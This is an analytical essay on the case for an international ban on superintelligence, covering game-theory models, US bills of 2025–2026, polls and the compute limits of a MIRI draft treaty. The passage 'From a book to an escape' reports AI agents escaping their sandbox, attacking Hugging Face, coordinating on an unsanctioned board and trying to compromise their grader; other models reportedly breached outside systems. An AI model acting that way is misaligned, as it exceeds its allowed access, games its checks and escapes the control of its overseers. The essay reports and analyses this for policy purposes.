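Roussel and colleagues describe three regions for two equal states. In "Preemption", below the first threshold, racing is the only stable outcome. In "Trust", between the two thresholds, the states face a stag hunt, in which racing and pausing are both stable. In "Safe Harmony", above the second threshold, each state would pause even if the other didn't.

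A big gap in capability creates a fourth possibility, "Subversion". With the 88 percent leader and a C of 2, the leader would pause whatever the laggard did, but the laggard would race because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. The paper describes the temptation to sprint as greatest when the states are evenly matched, but under its formulas the threshold for a mutual pause is lowest then, because the laggard becomes less willing to pause as the gap widens.

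A threshold of 1.6 is low if the catastrophe could be human extinction. Any state that accepted the 15 percent risk and faced an equal rival would probably be at least in the Trust region. This counters the claim that self-interest always favours racing, but the states would still need to trust each other.

The result also supports a pause more strongly than a lasting ban. When both states pause in this model, one of them still eventually gets a safe superintelligence, whereas neither would under a ban. The first threshold would still apply to equal states if each valued the present balance of power about halfway between winning and losing. The second would disappear, because a state that gave up for good would leave its racing rival certain to win, with the same 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Its restraint would therefore make nobody safer. Tan's model of preemption depends on the same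 point.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also conclude that the rivals face a problem of trust. They start from two beliefs that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to fight before it loses the race, so racing raises the risk of a great-power war as well as the risk of losing control of the AI. This is a good reply to people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage, but it has less force against those who expect only a large one.

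### What a leader could offer a laggard

If the laggard is harder to satisfy, the leader could offer it something in return for restraint. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares others.

In the model, two states can pay to do research in each period. A discovery in basic AI brings immediate benefits and has some chance of turning out to be transformative AI, in which case the state that found it wins the race. Research also occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they race from then on.

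The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader no longer has to worry about being overtaken. Both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

Whether rivals would keep the deal depends on how far ahead the leader is. In one numerical example, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good enough chance of overtaking. A leader that is three or more discoveries ahead is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

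Rivals would prefer a ban to a race when basic AI is useful enough that even a distant laggard would keep researching, but not so useful that the leader would lose too much by sharing it. If the benefits of basic AI are small, a laggard that is far enough behind will drop out or accept a deal. If they are very large, no deal is possible, however far behind the laggard is.

Less intuitively, high stakes can make the leader more willing to share. In the example, the loser of the race suffers a loss of 4 in every later period. If that loss falls to 1, the leader won't share at any gap, because it no longer fears a race enough.

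Paying a laggard to stay out of a race sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays cash, its lead keeps growing, and eventually it can stop paying without fearing a race. The laggard can foresee this and will want to start racing before then. The leader can foresee that too, so the deal may collapse before it begins. Sharing technology avoids the problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten a race.

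Stafford and Trager also consider the case where the laggard can research in secret. The bargain then fails in some cases but survives in others. It survives, for instance, when transformative AI is likely to be a long way off, because a laggard caught cheating would lose years of free technology. A state that believed it was months from superintelligence would be much harder to satisfy.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should forbid the spread of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to giving up the option of building one without getting anything in return, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see a Goldilocks effect here too: several of these countries were close enough to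 a weapon to be worth offering something in return, but most were not so close that they would refuse.

There is some evidence that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. This worry seems more serious for AI, because an older training method might help the laggard build the very system it has renounced. The bargain also restrains only the laggard, since the leader goes on to build transformative AI. A ban on superintelligence would require both to stop, and shared technology could at most be one of the rewards for remaining in the agreement.

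### How likely detection must be

Inspection games are a separate set of game-theory models in which an inspector with limited resources checks a party that may gain by breaking a rule. Avenhaus (2004) explains in *Applications of Inspection Games* that the inspector aims first to deter violations and second to detect any that still occur, as reliably and as soon as possible.

The probability of detection needed for deterrence follows from a short calculation. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if its rivals catch it, both measured against complying. If they catch it with probability p, its expected return from cheating is

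(1 − p)G − pL.

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

p > G/(G + L).

In two hypothetical cases, the state's chance of being detected must exceed 0.5 if G equals L, and 0.9 if G is nine times L.

Belief in a decisive prize raises the standard that verification must meet. Penalties have practical limits, so they can't keep pace with the value a government places on winning. If it thinks superintelligence would be worth 99 times any punishment its rivals could impose, even a 98 percent chance of detection won't deter it. Those who most strongly believe that the winner takes everything therefore have the most reason to demand very good verification and to doubt that a mediocre system would hold.

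Belief in the danger reduces the need for deterrence, because a state that cheats without being caught may still bring ruin on itself. In the first table, racing alone is worth 5 when the chance of losing control is 5 percent. If L is also 5, deterrence requires p to be above 0.5. When the chance is 20 percent, racing alone means a loss of 10, so a state that trusts its rival to comply needs no deterring. Verification still matters in that case because it shows each side that the other is complying.

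Fear of a cheating rival also makes cheating more attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma row, a state that believes its rival is already racing gains 9.5 instead of 5 by joining in. With L still at 5, the required probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.66, so a detection system that is good enough when relations are calm may be too weak in a crisis.

Only timely detection should count towards p. *Timely inspection and deterrence* adds to inspection games a "critical time", the longest a violation can go unnoticed before it defeats the agreement's purpose. For a superintelligence ban, that time ends when the cheater becomes too powerful to punish. Leaving aside how anyone would estimate such chances, if inspectors had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a hidden project each month, they would have a 72 percent chance of finding it within a year, but would need 22 months to reach 90 percent.

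Deterrence also depends on what the potential cheater believes about p. Surveillance that is certain to catch a violation won't deter a cheater who doesn't know about it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector does better if it can commit to its inspection strategy in advance. For example, a verifier could announce how often it will inspect but choose the dates at random.

### Doubtful states, loose companies and outsiders

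All these calculations use a state's own estimates, and a government may not believe in the danger. In the base case of Roussel and colleagues' model, a state puts the risk of catastrophe at 15 percent and keeps a mutual pause if C exceeds about 1.6. By their formula, if the state put the risk at 1 percent and racing gave the same boost, C would have to exceed about 38. They think perceptions of the danger are rising, and cite opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show much about whether a government would give up a lead.

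Rivals may also disagree about the risk. If one puts the chance of losing control of AI at 20 percent and the other puts it at 5, the first sees a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma. Verification has to be good enough to deter the second from cheating, even though the first would gladly comply with much weaker verification. Abraham and colleagues therefore regard a shared assessment of the risks as a condition for cooperation between the United States and China.

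Disagreement about the value of winning could help or hurt a moratorium. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays published with RAND, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI will overturn nuclear deterrence. If governments agreed with him, W would be lower and a moratorium easier to sustain. But the editors point out that a belief in AGI's power can shape what states do even if it is false.

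Sarah Kreps, another contributor, objects to slowing down for a different reason. She thinks the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, because states can't tell how far their rivals have got, so a long delay could make miscalculation more likely. She would prefer fast development that rivals can observe through methods such as tracking compute, auditing hardware and reading patterns of energy use. These are also the tools for verifying a ban, so her case is stronger against secrecy than against restraint. She also admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress to a secretive rival may put itself at a disadvantage.

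A sincere government might still fail to control what happens on its territory. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single rational actor, which they list among their model's limits. A ruling party facing an election may give up a long-term benefit for a short-term one, and a company may cheat without its government's knowledge. The detection formula also applies to a company, but with different values. Its executives could go to prison, which raises L, while its hoped-for profits may be far smaller than the value of world leadership. Vaynman and Volpe, also writing for Perry World House, suggest that companies may even want to join, because membership could bring government business and keep them from being shut out of lucrative markets. A foreign rival would still want evidence that the government could catch companies that stayed out.

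Most of these models have only two players. If ten states each had a 95 percent chance of complying, independently of the others, the chance that all ten did would be only about 60 percent. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international agreement to halt superintelligence, describes several ways outsiders could weaken such an agreement. Researchers could move to countries that hadn't joined. Firms there could undercut companies that bear the costs of compliance, and those companies would then lobby their own governments to stay out. Small states might decline to join because monitoring is expensive.

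The team answers that most outsiders wouldn't have the chips. A coalition that included the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all advanced production. It could offer newcomers supervised access to computing, and deny hardware and markets to states that refused. The two-player models are therefore more relevant than they would seem given the number of governments in the world, at least while frontier AI needs huge clusters. The team admits that progress in algorithms could erode the coalition's advantage, but expects that a state with little compute would need many years to achieve this.

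It offers North Korea as an example of how the world can respond to a state that defies a ban. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and suffered severe sanctions. This is not a very comforting precedent for superintelligence, because the sanctions did not stop North Korea from getting the bomb. The world has so far survived a nuclear-armed North Korea, but the team believes it would not survive a single uncontrolled superintelligence.

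## From warnings to prohibition bills, 2025–2026

In the United States, demand for a ban grew as the competition intensified, as would be expected if racing pushes societies towards prohibition. A popular book made the case for banning superintelligence in September 2025, and a year later members of both houses of Congress introduced bills to ban it. But Congress has passed neither bill, and the race has also given opponents of a ban one of their main arguments, that stopping would let China win.

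### From a book to an escape

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think one built with present methods would kill everyone, including the winners of the race to build it, and they want an international halt. In October 2025, when no superintelligence existed, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing one until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement.

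In July 2026, campaigners gained a real example of lost control. OpenAI was using a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test about 1,200 AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. OpenAI then paused some of its training and its work on Astra, its next model, which it released in September.

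Other companies had similar trouble. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during outside evaluations, and that a Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test gave it internet access. These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of a model during testing. They are weaker evidence that racing causes such failures, since a laboratory with no rivals could also set up a test badly, though a hurried one would probably do so more often.

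The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also dates from July. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) quotes its warning of a "real risk" that capabilities will accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control them. More than 1,000 people who build these systems thus called the speed itself dangerous, which fits the claim about racing better than the escape does. The employees asked Washington to help build the tools to slow down, but they did not ask for a ban.

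Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar request on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for acting now: the Hugging Face incident, and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which was shortening the time between models faster than safety research could keep up. Holland & Knight summarise his proposal in three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
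- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. A model that reached a certain level of hacking skill, for example, would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer went further.
- Governments, including undemocratic ones, would coordinate worldwide, with inspections to check compliance.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the call the same day. Competitors rarely ask for limits on their own product, so the agreement among these three suggests that each would prefer a slower race if the others slowed too. But a leading company can also gain from rules that hold back its rivals, so fear may not have been the only motive.

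### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released Astra the same day, and that the company's president said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day.

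The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from before the introduction, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. The first wording would have banned a model that only matched people at many tasks, and some people might have said that Astra already did.

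A system would also count as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. The ban on precursor characteristics could affect companies much sooner than the ban on superintelligence, depending on how regulators measured deception.

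The temporary pause would cover advanced systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's threshold. The Standard (2026) reports that companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause, or deploy any they had not yet released. The pause would begin immediately and, with no fixed end date, last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. A president who was slow to fill the department's posts would therefore prolong the pause, even if he disliked the law.

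After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. The department would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. For companies, the sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty", or forced dissolution.

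These measures would restrain the race between American companies but not between countries. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls against superintelligence abroad, but the domestic pause would take effect even if other countries had not paused. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to this.

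People worried about AI are also divided over the bill. Associated Press' *It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) names an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer among its supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Other bills are milder. S. 2938, which senators introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal agency publish guidelines, which Common Dreams describes as voluntary, for deploying AI agents safely.

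By December, Sanders and Casar's bills had not advanced beyond committee. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency". He plans to reintroduce his bill in January, because unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

### What Americans say they want

A poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published in October found that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent thought the pace was "about right" and 8 percent thought it was "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

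Polls taken before the summer's incidents found shares about as high as the 64 percent. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives 63 percent for US adults surveyed on 17–23 February. Another 16 percent were "not sure", and among those who chose an answer about the pace, about 75 percent said "too quickly". YouGov (2026) found 71 percent on 9–11 May. The pollsters asked slightly different questions, so the results don't establish that concern fell, but they give no sign that it jumped after July.

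Public support for slowing AI development dates back to at least 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72 percent of voters wanted to slow it down and 8 percent wanted to speed it up.

The parties may have moved apart on the pace of AI. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In the October poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said "too fast". President Trump's opposition to slowing down might explain the change, but so might differences between the polls.

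Thinking that AI is moving too fast is different from wanting to ban superintelligence, and fewer polls have asked about a ban. In another AI Policy Institute poll, of 1,118 people in September 2023, 63 percent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a prohibition, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. These shares total well over 100 percent, so at least a third of respondents must have supported both. Many people apparently don't see careful development and a halt as alternatives, so it is risky to treat either answer as a settled policy choice.

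Poll results also depend on wording. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Its report, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, says that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. The result is useful because the question mentioned China, but choosing a "careful approach" did not require respondents to give anything up. None of these questions asked whether people would support a ban that imprisoned violators, or a pause that China had not joined.

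Opposition to data centres is a third, separate position. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a Gallup finding that 70 percent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. In November's midterm elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them. Sanders, speaking in the Senate, called this "an unmistakable message". But someone can vote against a local data centre because of noise or electricity bills and still want American companies to build the best AI elsewhere.

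The midterms slightly improved the bill's prospects. According to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026), the Democrats, with whom Sanders sits, will have a Senate majority in January, but many in the party have not endorsed a ban. Most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto a bill that passed. Gioino also points out that only the president can declare a national emergency, so Sanders's declaration has no legal effect.

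### How much the race explains

Sanders's own record makes it hard to attribute the move to prohibition bills to a single cause. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), proposed in March, four months before the Hugging Face incident, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed laws to protect the public from AI. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include Musk's prediction that AI and robots "will replace all jobs" and Amodei's that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

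In September, Sanders talked about rogue agents and companies racing towards a cliff. By December, his list of concerns had grown again. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that his speech that month covered jobs, privacy, children's well-being, democracy, cyberattacks, disruption to banks and air travel, and extinction.

Incidents, fears about work and competition between developers all increased during 2026, so the order of events can't separate their effects. Competition may also have contributed to the other two by encouraging companies to rush testing and automate jobs quickly. The clearest change after July was in what Sanders wanted to prohibit, which went from buildings in March to a kind of AI in September. The incident probably contributed to that change by making it easier to imagine losing control of a model, but Sanders already wanted drastic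 limits. Interviews with lawmakers who began to support a ban only after July would be better evidence than the dates.

### Why governments and companies keep going

Trump cites the AI race as his reason for refusing to slow down, saying that regulation could let China overtake the United States. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said at the United Nations in September, where he also opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. His Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licences for new models, though it includes measures against national security risks. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said "we have to be careful".

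Racing therefore gives countries a reason to oppose a ban as well as a reason to demand one, much as in a prisoner's dilemma. But Trump also speaks as if winning would be worthwhile, so an agreement with China might ease his fear of being overtaken without satisfying his wish to win.

Beijing publicly objected to the terms of a slowdown. In his essay, Amodei asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, but also said that global pacing would need Chinese cooperation. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described the essay as a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China. The complaint has some merit, because a country that is behind would be giving up its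 chance to catch up and accepting rules that its rival's companies helped write. China also has its own ambitions, and its latest five-year plan calls on it to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

Companies have a more ordinary reason to continue, since their valuations depend on investors expecting further breakthroughs. They have still slowed down in places. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, reports that on 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors. The next day, Amazon unveiled a large new AI model called Ergo. The launch shows that restraint at one company needn't spread to others, though not that Amazon exploited Anthropic's restraint, since it must have been preparing Ergo long before Amodei's announcement.

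OpenAI expects to build superintelligence gradually, and its position also stops well short of a ban. Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with safeguards at each new level. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* contrasts this with Sanders's permanent prohibition on anyone building superintelligence.

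AI companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge many agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits to competition against the harm, but they treat some as illegal in themselves, including "naked" agreements between competitors simply to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow down this way, and that a safety justification would then be unlikely to save it. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research only partial protection from antitrust liability.

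The firm says a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research very differently if each company still set its own timetable. But that agreement lacks the promise that would stop the race, because each company could still speed up whenever it liked. Amodei acknowledged the difficulty and suggested government mediation or antitrust waivers. His first step, placing evaluators inside each company, avoids the problem because a company can do it alone.

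Antitrust law is a much smaller obstacle to a ban than to a voluntary agreement to slow down. The Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors, but Congress can pass a law that imposes the same limit on every company. Companies that sincerely want to slow down therefore have a reason to ask for legislation.

### The White House accord and the talks with China

The Trump administration has so far accepted measures much weaker than a ban. In September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on safety controls. Reuters (2026) reports that the administration and the companies later agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce a process for detecting models that access computer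 systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by that date.

These controls address the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. They do not limit what a company may build, and a rival government would not trust an auditor hired by the company to verify compliance.

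Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, discussed AI in Washington in September. According to the American account, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and to set up a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese account says AI "must be kept under human control". War on the Rocks (2026) points out that neither the dialogue nor the channel would restrain development, and that neither includes any means of enforcement or verification.

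It compares them instead to the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A hotline could help if an escaped American AI agent attacked a Chinese network, because Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing assumed the attack was deliberate. It would do little to expose a secret training run, since the government running it would have no reason to report it.

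The two leaders met again in November, this time in China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Even a written commitment would have governed only how armed forces use AI, leaving both countries free to develop it. In September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspections would have been a first step towards verification, but the two governments have announced none.

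## What a ban would prohibit, and where it draws the line

Even if the United States and China agreed to inspections, their inspectors could not look for superintelligence itself, because nobody has built one to compare a suspect system with. Testing for it would also be dangerous, since a system that passed might already be beyond anyone's control. A workable ban therefore has to forbid something that people can observe before a system becomes superintelligent. What the ban forbids determines who has to stop working and what a cheater can get away with.

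### Why a definition isn't enough

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The Sanders and Casar bill has a similar clause, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). An inspector could not apply either definition to a model that is still in training.

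MIRI's team would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft therefore limits computing operations and chips, which inspectors can count. It also limits some kinds of research, although inspectors can't count research in the same way. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so a verifier would have to prove only that a training run was too big, not what the developer intended.

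Aaron Scher, a member of the team, explains why the limits come so early in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), where he compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver doesn't know where the edge is, so it makes sense to brake now. This won't persuade people who doubt that there is a cliff, but it does explain why the team favors a low limit when it doesn't know where the danger begins.

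### What the MIRI draft forbids

Article I commits each country not to build superintelligence and not to permit work that materially advances towards it. Articles II and IV turn this into numbers:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must report the run in advance and give inspectors access to its code and data. It may use only techniques on an approved list, and it needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
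- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Post-training has a lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP.

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

The limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. They had released many of these for anyone to download, and no treaty could take those copies back. The draft lets people keep using existing models but counts any further training as post-training, so the limit stops anyone from legally making them much more capable.

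The draft's main limit is slightly below the frontier of August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art at that time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The draft would thus stop developers from repeating training runs they had already done. MIRI's team cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, because its limits were low enough that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

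Article V covers hardware. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, move it to a declared facility or declare its current one, and register it. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one task. Three standard eight-chip servers in the same building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

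The limit of 16 is a compromise. Scher's talk in August 2025 used eight, and an earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes 16 as twice the limit that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls clearly safe. A lower limit would leave less room for cheating but would be harder for governments to enforce. MIRI's team expects clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Article VI would also put chip factories under monitoring, and could cap their annual output so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty.

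Article VIII restricts research, because better methods can make up for less computing. It covers four kinds:

- training methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or make it much cheaper to train
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or evading the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Officials would sort this work into "controlled" research, which scientists could do under monitoring, and "banned" research, which countries could not fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities. That boundary could be hard to draw, since a better training method from a medical project might work as well in a chatbot. The draft would therefore have each country set up a secure way for scientists to report such discoveries.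 Scher considers the research ban one of the plan's weak points, because other countries would struggle to check compliance.

### Lines in other proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) predates MIRI's draft and has the same main limit. It would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and require regulation from 10²¹ FLOP. Developers of systems between the two limits would have to show that they follow safeguards, such as outside audits, but would not need approval from foreign inspectors.

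Miotti's treaty is much harsher on existing models, because it bars countries from allowing anyone to possess or use them, as well as develop them. It would apparently have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which was already public in 2023 and, by MIRI's account, was the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. As written, the treaty also has a gap, because it counts only 32-bit operations and developers often train with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which chips can process faster. MIRI's draft avoids this by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

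The House version of the Sanders and Casar bill generally uses a line of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only to decide which systems its temporary pause covers. That line would allow training another DeepSeek-V3, which MIRI's would prohibit. The bill's permanent ban depends on definitions of superintelligence and its precursors. Casar also said the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Recursive self-improvement is closer to what people fear than a count of operations is, but it would be harder to define and detect.

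S. 2938, a 2025 bill in the U.S. Congress that would set up federal testing of advanced AI, uses a still higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It would let a cabinet secretary propose a different definition later, which is sensible for any law that uses compute as a proxy.

### What the limits mean in chips and days

The table below converts the limits into running time on H100 chips. MIRI's draft rates an H100 at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs fall short of this, so the table uses 4 × 10¹⁴, about 40 percent of that rate. It also assumes that the chips run continuously without failures and that their links are fast enough to keep them busy.

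| Training compute (FLOP) | What starts there | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Regulation under Miotti's treaty | 1.8 days | 42 minutes |
| 10²² | Monitoring under MIRI's draft | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10²³ | MIRI's prohibition on post-training | 6 months | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's and Miotti's prohibitions on training | 5 years | 29 days |
| 10²⁵ | The House bill's pause | 50 years | 9.5 months |

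The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered would thus need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI estimates two years, because its team assumes 50 percent efficiency and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's top speed. On either estimate, the limit on clusters supports the limit on training, since few people would start a forbidden run that takes years on ageing hardware.

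A cheater with 1,000 chips would need only a month. At the 2025 price, those chips would cost about $31 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. But the table covers only the final run, and a developer usually goes through experiments and failed attempts first.

A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could in principle perform 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, although it would be hard to use so many chips efficiently on such a small run. An inspector who visited once a month could easily miss the run.

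### How the line moves

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing, which is called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a safety margin of M lasts for

log M / log r years.

If the smallest run that could produce a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP today and the limit is 10²⁴, the margin is tenfold. That margin would last about two years if the compute needed falls threefold a year, and about 15 months if it falls sixfold. At the threefold rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could produce a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ produces now, and MIRI's draft would not require permission for it. The real margin is unknown because nobody knows the least compute that could produce a dangerous model.

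The rate is uncertain too. MIRI's team takes its threefold figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold fall per year, so sixfold would be slightly above the range.

Estimates disagree partly because researchers measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which misses much of the recent gain from post-training and longer reasoning. Progress is also uneven. They estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of average progress. An average that includes a jump like this may overstate progress in most years and greatly understate it in the year of the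 next jump.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured gain from better algorithms depends on training at large scale, and that small models have improved far more slowly than people had assumed. If that is right, it helps a ban, because a cheater with few chips could train only small models.

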